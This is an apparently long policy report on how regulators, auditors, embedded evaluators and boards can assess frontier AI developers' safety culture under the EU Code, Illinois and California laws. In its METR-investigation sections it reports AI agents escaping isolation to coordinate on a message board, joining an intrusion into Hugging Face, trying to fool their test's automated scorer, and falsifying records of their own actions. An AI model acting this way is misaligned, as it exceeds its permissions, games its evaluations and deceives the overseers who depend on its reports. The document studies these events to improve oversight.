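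| Incentives and independence protect those who assess risk from pressure | Executives, directors and the staff concerned | Anyone with access to pay rules and reporting lines, such as a director |
| Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels for doing so and understand the framework | Management, and whoever it shows the results to | Anyone who can examine the questions, the response rate and the answers |
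| Staff use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on their reports | Those who run the channels; each person who reports, for their own case | Anyone who can choose past cases and open the files |
| The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and makes the policy easy to find | Employees; the public, if the company publishes the policy | Employees; the public, for publication only |
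| The company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks | The people concerned, and anyone they tell | A court or regulator that can take evidence |

Employees can see at least part of every item, but the public can verify only half of one item. The public can check that a company's whistleblower policy is on its website, but not that the company reminds its workers of the policy each year.

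The AI Office could obtain more, although documents would be much better evidence for some items than for others. It could ask for the e-mail in which a chief executive explained the framework to staff, but employees would still be better judges of the executive's tone because they also hear what the executive says when a launch is running late. Records of decisions could also miss disagreement, because people may have learned not to object when someone is taking minutes.

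Incentives are easier to check because companies write them down. A regulator that read the bonus rules could see whether the people who test a model for dangerous abilities earn more if the model launches on time. The regulator could also see whether those testers report to the executive in charge of the launch.

The indicators on surveys and reporting channels depend on results. A survey counts only if staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, but the company chooses the questions and Measure 8.3 sets no minimum response rate. A reporting channel counts only if it is actively used and the company acts appropriately on the reports, and a yearly total of reports can't show whether the company did so.

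Retaliation is the hardest item to verify because a company can call a dismissal a redundancy. An investigator would have to compare how the company treated the dismissed employee with how it treated colleagues who had not reported anything.

Measure 8.3 doesn't oblige a signatory to send the AI Office its survey results or complaint files. The company's safety framework must describe, at a high level, how it assesses and reduces systemic risk under the chapter. METR (2025) reads this broadly, and its model framework for signatories has a section on promoting a healthy risk culture. The AI Office has to ask for anything beyond this high-level description. Signatories must keep track of their risk processes and "key decisions" so that they can produce the evidence on request.

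### Who is responsible, and with what resources

Measures 8.1 and 8.2 concern the company's structure, which outsiders can check more easily than attitudes. A signatory is presumed to have allocated responsibility properly if, among other things, a board committee or similar body oversees systemic risk, a senior executive who doesn't also run research or products monitors it, and an internal audit function checks the work. Stelling and colleagues found little of this in the frameworks they graded in 2025. Signatories must now describe how they allocate these responsibilities in the framework they send to the AI Office, so the Office should be able to see any gaps.

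The company's management bodies must also oversee whether the people responsible for systemic risk get enough staff, money, information and computing power. Jan Leike complained about a shortage of computing power for safety work at OpenAI. The AI Office could now ask a signatory how much computing power its safety staff requested and how much they received.

### The framework and its changelog

A signatory must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework, and of every update, within five business days of approving it. Each update must include a changelog explaining what changed and why. When Google DeepMind and xAI weakened their wording in 2025, readers had to find the changes and guess at the reasons. The AI Office should now get the changes and the reasons from any signatory, although a company can still give an uninformative reason.

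The assessment that each signatory makes of its own framework, at least every 12 months, may be more revealing. It must record any time the company failed to follow the framework, and why. Suppose a framework requires a full set of tests before launch, and a team skipped two of them to meet a deadline. A candid record of this, with a plan to prevent it from happening again, would be good evidence about the company's culture, and more convincing than three years of reported perfect compliance.

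The Code requires signatories to send the AI Office the framework and its updates, but it doesn't require them to send the assessment. The AI Office may therefore have to request the assessment, and the Code gives the public no right to it.

### What a Model Report adds to a system card

A signatory must write a Model Report before it puts a model on the EU market, and send it to the AI Office by the time of launch. The report must be unredacted unless a national security law requires redactions. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, but the company must promptly send its reasons for going ahead with the launch.

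Suppose a developer tests whether its new model could carry out serious cyberattacks, and its system card meets the legal minimum. The right-hand column uses invented facts to show the kind of detail that the Model Report must contain.

| | System card | Model Report |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Outside evaluators took part | They could use only the version with safeguards switched on, and had little computing power |
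| Result | The model is below the company's threshold | It scored 47% on the main test, and the threshold is 50% |
| Raw evidence | None | At least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation |
| Decision to launch | The company judged the risk acceptable | The evaluators advised another round of tests, and executives decided to launch without one |
| What would change the decision | Not stated | The reasoning fails if users can connect the model to better hacking tools |

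A reader of the system card would have little reason to worry, but an official with the Model Report could see that the company had a small safety margin, gave its testers weak access and then overrode their advice. One such launch might be defensible. If the next three reports showed the same pattern, the reports alone would give the official good evidence that the company usually puts launch dates ahead of safety concerns.

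The official would still be reading the company's own account, which might leave out an employee who had objected. But the Code offers some checks. The AI Office can ask for a much larger random sample of test transcripts, which would help it see whether the model failed a task or the testers stopped too early. Outside evaluators can send details of their access and resources directly to the AI Office, instead of having the developer describe them. Signatories must also include any available reports by the evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow.

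The AI Office also sees how a company's view of a model changes. A signatory must update its report if something seriously undermines its reasons for launching the model, such as a serious incident or a near miss. For its most capable models, it must also usually update the report at least every six months. A prompt update after a near miss is the kind of leading indicator the public rarely sees.

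### What the public gets

Signatories have to publish summaries of their framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They can remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They don't have to publish a summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. A Model Report summary has to include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment's results and the safeguards, but it doesn't have to explain how the company decided to launch the model.

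The company makes the first judgement about whether publication is necessary. The Code is better read as favouring publication, because outside researchers often find problems that a developer and a regulator have missed, and they need enough information to know where to look. But the company could argue that the AI Office already has the full report and that a public summary would not reduce any risk. This dispute matters less for large developers under SB 53, which have to publish similar documents anyway.

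The Code's promise on independent research is more useful to the public. Signatories commit to giving outside evaluators free access to their most capable models after launch, and not to retaliate against those who follow certain rules and publish what they find. A company can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. Evaluators can say publicly if a company breaks this promise, so outsiders don't have to rely on the company's word.

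Article 78 of the AI Act covers everything a company sends to the AI Office under the chapter, and it requires the authorities to keep information confidential, including trade secrets. This may encourage companies to be candid, as in California. But if a system card gave a flattering picture of weak testing, officials who had read the Model Report would know and might not be free to explain what was wrong with the card. The public would have to wait for the Commission to take formal action.

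### Incident reports

Signatories must tell the AI Office about serious incidents within a fixed number of days after learning that their model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

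Under the Code, a cybersecurity breach is a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt, which is not the case under most of California's definitions. The company must describe the chain of events that led to the incident, and later add an analysis of the root causes and any related pattern of near misses. A full report on the Hugging Face intrusion should therefore cover the warnings that OpenAI's staff saw in May and June.

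OpenAI reported that intrusion to the AI Office. Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their incidents before the public heard, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI went public a day after linking its models to the break-in, so it must have told the Commission within about a day of making that link, while the Code allows five days.

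OpenAI was less forthcoming about RubyGems, an online software registry. In September, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the claim about the flaw. A Commission spokesperson said the company had filed no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

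Euractiv also wrote that OpenAI had not reported a case in which its agents turned a German-language website into an improvised chat forum. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that, according to the Commission, OpenAI did. OpenAI may have filed the report between the two articles, or one of them may be wrong. Outside researchers discovered this incident too.

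The AI Act leaves some doubt about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it, so how a company handles borderline cases is informative. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI reads the duty narrowly. A company that wanted the regulator to know about early warnings would also report doubtful cases, since the Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. But OpenAI may sincerely regard agents that collect public information as minor. The public can weigh these explanations only because the Commission was willing to confirm whether a report existed, though the contents of reports remain confidential.

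### Do the rules cover a model in testing?

Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face intrusion. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (Küsters) concludes that the intrusion probably falls outside the reporting rules because of this exemption. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the intrusion was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

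The facts support both sides. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal one it had never released. But the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and was already on sale in Europe. A Commission official told Euronews that the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market.

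The case for reporting this incident is stronger because it involved a released model. If the next incident involved only unreleased models, the exemption would be harder to overcome. Signatories have promised to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development before release, but their lawyers could argue that a voluntary code cannot extend the Act. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and legal experts were already asking in September whether the EU should change the law to cover models in testing.

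If the exemption does apply, reporting is voluntary, and so better evidence of a developer's priorities.

### What the AI Office can demand

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation, so a European fine is much more likely to influence executives' decisions.

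The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that same month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August, which fits the earlier date better. One group of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

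Mondaq describes the requests as legally binding, but Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies before the regulator, reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". The Commission can also issue a stricter kind of request by formal decision. It is therefore uncertain how far a company could have refused to answer. A company that does answer can be fined for a misleading reply.

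The Commission did not name the recipients in August. In October, its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the AI Office had asked about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about their models' break-ins because the AI Office considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The topics match those of August, so these may be the same letters. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reported that the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty by mid-October.

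The AI Office's dissatisfaction is informative because the public had relied on much of the same voluntary disclosure. Risk culture is not among the topics made public, although an answer about monitoring might explain who receives an alert and who can stop a test. It is also unclear how much the AI Office can check. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, and warned that its few staff were constantly working to urgent deadlines.

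### A channel for people inside

The same experts argued in 2025 that existing law did not protect AI whistleblowers well enough. They asked the AI Office to set up its own reporting channel, with anonymous communication, deadlines for responses and clear rules on trade secrets. Without one, the AI Office would get most of its information about developers from the developers themselves.

The Commission launched a whistleblower tool in late November 2025. Employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies can use it (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can write in any official EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous. Legal protection against retaliation under the EU's Whistleblower Directive began only on 2 August 2026 (Creatives Unite, 2025, *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*), so anyone who used the tool in its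 first eight months took a greater risk. The directive may also do little for an engineer with a Californian employment contract.

The European Commission says the tool includes a secure inbox through which officials can ask a whistleblower follow-up questions without learning who they are. This could help the AI Office verify what companies tell it. If a tester wrote that managers had cut an evaluation short, officials could ask which one and when, then request the company's records of it and compare them with its Model Report.

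## What can auditors and embedded evaluators see?

The AI Office learns about a developer mainly from documents that the developer wrote. Auditors and outside evaluators can sometimes observe the developer more directly, because a company may let them test its models, read its files or work in its offices. Companies tend to describe all three arrangements as working with independent experts, but how much the experts learn about safety culture depends on the kind of access they have.

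### Testing, reading and working inside

| Kind of access | What the outsider works with | Signs of safety culture within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | The model, sometimes with its safeguards switched off | How much time the company allows for tests; whether it fixes what the testers find |
| Reviewing documents and decisions | Minutes, incident files, budgets, records of past concerns | Whether staff followed the safety framework; who overruled whom, and why |
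| Working inside the company | People and meetings, over days or months | Whether staff speak up; how managers take bad news; what everyone takes for granted |

An evaluator who only tests a model learns almost nothing about the people who built it. A model might refuse to help with a cyberattack because its developer takes the risk seriously or because the developer's lawyers insisted, and the test result would be the same. The evaluator can learn a little from how the company handles the testing. If the evaluator reports a serious flaw and the company launches the model unchanged two days later, that is a bad sign, but the evaluator won't know who made the decision or whether anyone argued against it.

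Auditors can use documents to review decisions like that one, but who chooses the documents matters a great deal. Suppose a tenth of the safety concerns that staff raised last year never got a proper answer. An auditor who picked 30 concerns at random would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9^30) of finding at least one that the company had neglected, but if the company picked the 30, the chance could be zero.

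Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy provides for a narrower form of document access, outside review of the company's Risk Reports. A reviewer can judge whether a report's reasoning is sound. But a finished report contains little about the disagreements that came before it, and an outsider would learn more about the culture from those.

An embedded evaluator can watch these disagreements happen. One who spends three months with a safety team will probably be there when a test overruns close to a launch date. Staff may behave better while the evaluator is present, though that is hard to keep up for months. They may also avoid confiding in someone whose report their executives will read.

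### The levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for audits of this sort. It calls for independent experts to verify developers' safety and security claims, and to judge their practices against relevant standards, using "deep, secure access to non-public information". Auditors would also examine the whole organisation, including how it makes decisions about safety, because a model can cause harm without ever going on sale. Six months later, an unreleased OpenAI model carried out most of the intrusion into Hugging Face.

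Audits differ in how much confidence they justify, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What auditors can speak to | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on what the company tells them | The best of current practice; recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | Recommended as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
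| AAL-3 | The company's systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | All of this, and whether the company has deceived them about anything important | Not yet feasible |

If the best current practice is AAL-1, even a good audit today mostly examines a system. Auditors can begin to assess safety culture at AAL-2.

Auditors need more access at higher levels. Brundage and colleagues list model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. The last three are the useful ones for judging culture. For example, records of computing power could show whether Jan Leike's safety team at OpenAI had too little of it, as he complained, and interviews could establish whether anyone inside the company had protested.

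Brundage and colleagues class safety culture, like governance, as slow to change. They recommend periodic deep assessments of it, automated monitoring of fast-changing things such as a model's behaviour, and extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident. This is mostly sensible, since a company's shared assumptions don't need weekly checks. But people's willingness to speak up can collapse in days if a manager dismisses someone who objected. The extra reviews should therefore cover culture too, especially after an incident that staff had warned about.

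Auditors also need words for what they find. A well-known scale, from "pathological" to "generative", comes from the sociologist Ron Westrum, who classified organisations by how they handle information:

- In a **pathological** organisation, people hide bad news because those in charge punish whoever brings it.
- In a **bureaucratic** organisation, people may report bad news through the proper channel, but it tends to stay in one department.
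- In a **generative** organisation, people go looking for bad news, and whoever can act on it hears about it.

OpenAI's handling of the warning signs in May 2026 looks closest to the middle of the scale, because what one team saw did not reach the leaders who later needed it. If the team had tried to tell them and someone had ordered it to stop making trouble, the company would be nearer the pathological end. A single grade for all of OpenAI would also hide differences between teams.

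Some of the people behind *Frontier AI Auditing* have an interest in its success because they work for METR, Apollo Research or UL Solutions, which assess AI systems or could sell audits of them. Their argument that companies should not assess their own work is still good, and they are open about how much their own field has to improve.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion is a rare case in which outsiders worked inside a developer after an incident and then published the terms of their access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, describes the investigation.

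| Term | What was agreed or provided |
|---|---|
| Time | Six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts of what agents did and how they reasoned; more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent each other |
| People | Nine OpenAI researchers, interviewed in some depth |
| Out of reach | The main model involved, and direct access to data on OpenAI's infrastructure |
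| Scope | Seven questions about the agents; OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July |
| Money | No fee, but about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the general scope and terms |

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but the investigators found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an improvised message board and that about 700 of those had joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how their test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Their reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their task. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions, though only in what looked like small trials.

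OpenAI originally planned to give the investigators two days and about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion, but it let them stay longer. They pointed out gaps, and by the third visit OpenAI had given them a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the message board. They say that each return visit substantially deepened their understanding and led them to revise the report. If OpenAI had held them to two days, the public would have got a less reliable account from the same investigators.

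They also checked whether the larger set was complete. They tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages from the agents to transcripts, and concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This let outsiders verify OpenAI's claim that it had handed over nearly everything. They had to take OpenAI's word for some other claims, such as that the transcripts were unredacted, although they noticed no sign of tampering. An audit at the highest of the four assurance levels would have to rule out tampering.

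A more unusual weakness is that the investigators had far too much text to read and gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, copies of which had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and in one case it described an agent's plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues found no case of the model lying to them but were not confident that they would have noticed. Relying on a developer's own model to examine that developer puts auditors in an awkward position, even if nobody intends to mislead them. They could cross-check the analysis with a competitor's model, but the developer would have to let the competitor receive its confidential data or run the competitor's model on its own premises.

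### What METR did not get to ask

The investigation shows much more about the behavior of OpenAI's agents than about that of its staff, because the two sides had agreed on that focus. The alert of 27 June fell within the period under investigation, but nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later.

On 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for how outsiders should investigate such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to ask whether training had reinforced the bad behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the causes. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months. OpenAI agreed to six questions similar to ones in the proposal, but not to those on causes and remedies.

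OpenAI also added a seventh question, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to what the agents did. The answer was yes, because an estimated 30–40% of the tasks were impossible to complete as intended, which pushed agents to look for ways to cheat. This finding is useful, but the question was also the one most likely to shift some of the blame away from OpenAI.

The investigators still obtained one piece of evidence about the company. Several researchers told them that the models had repeatedly set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. OpenAI had also said this at a security conference, but hearing it from individual employees suggests that it was openly known among researchers. The agreed scope did not cover whether the researchers had told their managers.

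How OpenAI treated its visitors is also evidence. It brought them in while its own inquiry was still running, made nine researchers available to talk during a very busy period, and gave them more data when they asked. A company that wanted only the appearance of scrutiny could have done much less. OpenAI was very open about its models' behavior but guarded about its managers' actions.

Some readers thought the terms were unacceptable. One commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* accused OpenAI of imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American plane crashes, and wanted legislators to compel it if companies would not volunteer. The criticism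 of the scope is fair, but in July 2026 there would probably have been no investigation without the restrictions, and the terms did not stop the investigators from speaking bluntly. One of them, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "a major warning shot" and added that it might be the last one.

OpenAI drew on the investigation for its own report, which METR did not see in advance and did not check. Where the two reports agree, that does not amount to two separate confirmations.

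### Illinois makes audits compulsory

Illinois has come closer than any other state to what the commenter wanted. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the state's new law will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which neither California nor New York requires. The requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first counts as a large developer, whichever is later.

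The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* otherwise follows SB 53 closely, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue and the same four kinds of critical safety incident. The developer picks and pays the auditor, but it cannot make the fee depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have shown competence for the work, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety.

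The audit is about compliance. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially met its duties, which include publishing a safety framework, following it, and not making misleading claims about catastrophic risk. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass easily. The words "safety culture" do not appear among the things that the auditor must assess, but two parts of the report could reveal something about it:

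- **Deviations.** If the developer departed from its duties in a material way, the auditor has to describe what happened and explain the rationale. "The team skipped two tests because the launch date would not move" is a statement about priorities.
- **Internal controls.** The auditor has to assess these in detail, including the "designation and empowerment" of the senior people responsible for them. A company can designate a safety executive with one line on an organisation chart. To judge whether the executive has any power, an auditor would have to look for occasions when that person tried to stop something.

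Legislators gave auditors a right to all "materials" reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents, but did not mention interviews. Auditors should probably ask for interviews in the contract, because a reluctant developer could otherwise argue that handing over files is enough. The developer can also make auditors read the files on its premises and restrict their note-taking. That protects trade secrets but makes it harder for auditors to compare files they read months apart.

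The anonymous channel for staff concerns and the ban on retaliation are in a different section of the law from the one auditors must check. An auditor who does only the required checks could give a company a clean report without reading its complaint files, which are among the best evidence about its culture.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The developer makes the redactions itself, under much the same rules as in California. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the law still lets the developer keep its redactions. The public and the state could therefore see the same redacted report, which is more than the public sees under the EU Code but less than a regulator sees under it.

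A developer that skipped the audit would risk a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations, according to the version of the bill before the Illinois General Assembly prior to final passage. A large developer could afford that every year, but it would find it harder to explain to customers why it had no audit report when its competitors did.

Illinois lets a developer comply with a federal standard instead of the state's only if the federal standard includes independent audits that are about as strict or stricter.

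### California will approve auditors that nobody has to hire

California dropped compulsory audits from SB 53 but returned to auditing in September 2026 with SB 813, whose final text is reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must decide how auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems can apply to become "independent verification organizations", and how it will suspend those that mislead it or have conflicts of interest.

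The law states explicitly that developers do not have to engage an assessment organisation. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". A developer that wants an assessment chooses the organisation and can pay it market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the outcome.

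The agency has to consider whether an organisation can assess the risks of AI systems and stay independent of its clients, but not whether it knows how to interview staff or judge a culture. Each approved organisation will send the agency and the Legislature an annual report on its methods, funding and governance. The report need not include what the organisation found at the companies it assessed, so the public may learn nothing about the developers from it.

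A developer might still hire an auditor hoping for some protection in court. An early draft of the law, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves along with the later versions, would have let courts presume that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm. This makes audits a better sign of safety culture, because the presumption would have given companies a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

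A companion measure, AB 1405, would regulate auditors' conduct. According to CalMatters' summary, registered AI auditors would have to avoid any client in which they have an interest that could impair their objectivity, and could not seek or accept a job with a client while taking part in its audit. They would give the client a report with a signed statement that they had followed the rules, so outsiders would depend on the client to share the report.

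| | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | What the auditor examines | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI and METR, by agreement | No fee; OpenAI gave free use of its models | The agents' behaviour | The report, with OpenAI's redactions |
| Illinois | The developer | The developer | Compliance and internal controls | A summary and a redacted report |
| California, SB 813 | Any developer that wants an assessment | The developer may pay | Risks of AI systems, and controls needed to comply with state law | The agency's criteria; no findings required |

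### The White House accord and the embedded evaluators

Developers have also promised outside scrutiny that no law requires. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House on 29 September 2026 that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce the accord. Before giving a signature much weight, an outsider would want to know who chooses the auditor, whether the auditor may examine decisions as well as models, and who can read the audit results.

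Embedded evaluators could see more than any auditor who visits once a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to them in an essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Outsiders can hold both companies to this by asking for the evaluators' names, their start dates and the clause in their contracts about publishing.

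METR's three visits suggest what embedding could add. The investigators thought a recurring term in the agents' messages was the name of a project phase, and learned only on their third visit that it was the name of an agent. People make the same kind of mistake about a company's culture, and correcting it takes time and conversation. An evaluator who had been at OpenAI since the spring might have heard about the message boards in May through casual conversation.

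Evaluators who stay for a year risk coming to see things as their hosts do. They make friends on the safety team, learn which worries people there regard as naive, and may start to share the assumptions they were supposed to notice. Rotating evaluators would help, but some of what they had learned would be lost.

### Who the auditor depends on

Companies usually pay their own auditors, and a ban on results-based payment removes only part of this conflict of interest. For example, an auditor that charges a developer $3 million a year and expects to keep the contract for five years has $12 million in future fees to lose when it writes its first report, even if nothing in the contract links its pay to the result. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor, and urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. They also recommend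 disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before anyone moves between a developer and an auditor. AB 1405's ban on taking a job with a client would apply only during the audit, so an auditor could join the client a month later.

An auditor that takes no payment from a company can still depend on it for access. METR took no payment from OpenAI, yet Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that METR's work relies on good relationships with developers. They knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and they write that this "impacted judgment calls" while drafting and negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions, and they deserve credit for disclosing the pressure. Readers should assume that other evaluators feel it too but don't disclose it.

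A legal right of access would remove much of that pressure. Illinois will require a developer to have an audit every year, even if it disliked the last one, though it can still change auditors. Brundage and colleagues also propose a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that supervises the accountants of American public companies, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. California will go part of the way, since its agency will be able to suspend the organisations it approves. Illinois has no list of approved auditors, but a developer there could choose one that California has approved. If it didn't, outsiders could fairly ask why.

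The remaining weak point is publication, because a developer that can redact a report can remove the part that matters. METR partly solved this problem in its report to OpenAI. The report contained over 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version. But METR had secured the right to state at the top whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the two sides could not agree on how to describe. METR stated that nothing removed was important to its conclusions, except where the text says otherwise. Readers who can't see the redacted material therefore have the word of an evaluator who did. In Illinois, the developer will describe its own redactions. A sentence from the auditor on whether the redactions affect what a reader would conclude would be easy to add and more useful than the developer's description.

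Brundage and colleagues accept that the public will often get only a summary, and recommend that the full report go to the company's executives and board. The directors would then see what the developer had redacted from the public version.

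## What do board members see that outsiders do not?

Directors can see far more than an audit report contains. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, and a Delaware director can inspect the company's records for any purpose related to the job. In practice, though, most directors are part-time and read what management sends them before a meeting.

| What can reach a board | What directors could learn | What they may miss unless they ask |
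|---|---|---|
| Summary of staff concerns | How many people objected, and how the company responded | The wording of the objections |
| Incident report | What went wrong, and how long the response took | Earlier alerts that staff judged harmless |
| Request to launch a model despite open objections | Who wants to go ahead, who doesn't, and why | Objections that somebody dropped under pressure the day before |
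| Budget and staffing of safety teams | Whether the teams have the people and computing power they were promised | What the teams requested and didn't get |
| Audit findings | Whether staff follow the safety framework | Findings that executives softened, if the report passes through them first |

Directors can miss things even when executives are honest. The OpenAI leaders who handled the security incident of 5 July 2026 had not heard about the warning signs from May, so even a candid report from them to the board that week would have left those signs out.

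### The quarterly reports under SB 53

SB 53 entitles directors to see what employees report through an anonymous channel, whether or not management wants to share it. Large developers must run this channel for covered employees, those who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. They must share "the disclosures and responses" with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, according to the enacted text in AGORA's archive of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025).

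On a plain reading of SB 53, directors should get the reports themselves, not just a count of how many came in and how many are closed. But the Legislature didn't specify who prepares the material, so an executive could still shorten it. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research institute LawAI, argues that the quarterly updates ensure that the board has an accurate overview of employees' concerns. That is optimistic, because directors will hear only from staff who trust the channel, and only about possible breaches of the law or catastrophic dangers.

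The reports may also reach directors too late to affect a launch. Suppose a company shares them with its directors on the last day of each quarter. On 2 October, a tester reports that her team skipped a required test, and the model launches on 1 November. The directors might not find out until 31 December, 60 days after the launch. The tester has a right to monthly updates, so she could have heard from the company twice by then.

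If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that person, though the other officers and directors must still get it. The exception doesn't prohibit sharing, so a company could show its chief executive a report that accuses the chief executive. It also doesn't apply to a report that criticises an executive's favourite project without accusing the executive of wrongdoing.

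The state has little power to punish a company that fails to give its directors the quarterly reports. SB 53's $1 million penalty applies to the transparency rules, while the quarterly reports fall under the Labor Code, where the maximum fine is $10,000 per violation, according to LawAI. Neither OES nor the public is entitled to see the reports, so outsiders would probably learn of a failure only if a director or employee complained.

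### What OpenAI's directors were not told

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired chief executive Sam Altman and said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and he was back four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him then left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

Helen Toner, one of those directors, said on a podcast in 2024 that the board learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from Twitter. She also said that Altman had repeatedly given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they couldn't tell how well those processes worked. Bret Taylor, who became chairman after the firing, replied that OpenAI was disappointed that she kept revisiting these issues. He pointed to a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had found that a breakdown in trust, not concerns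 about product safety, led to the firing. The firm also concluded that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the review.

The review and Toner's account are easier to reconcile than the exchange suggests. A board that can't trust the chief executive's reports has no good way to judge whether the company's products are safe, even if no particular product worries it.

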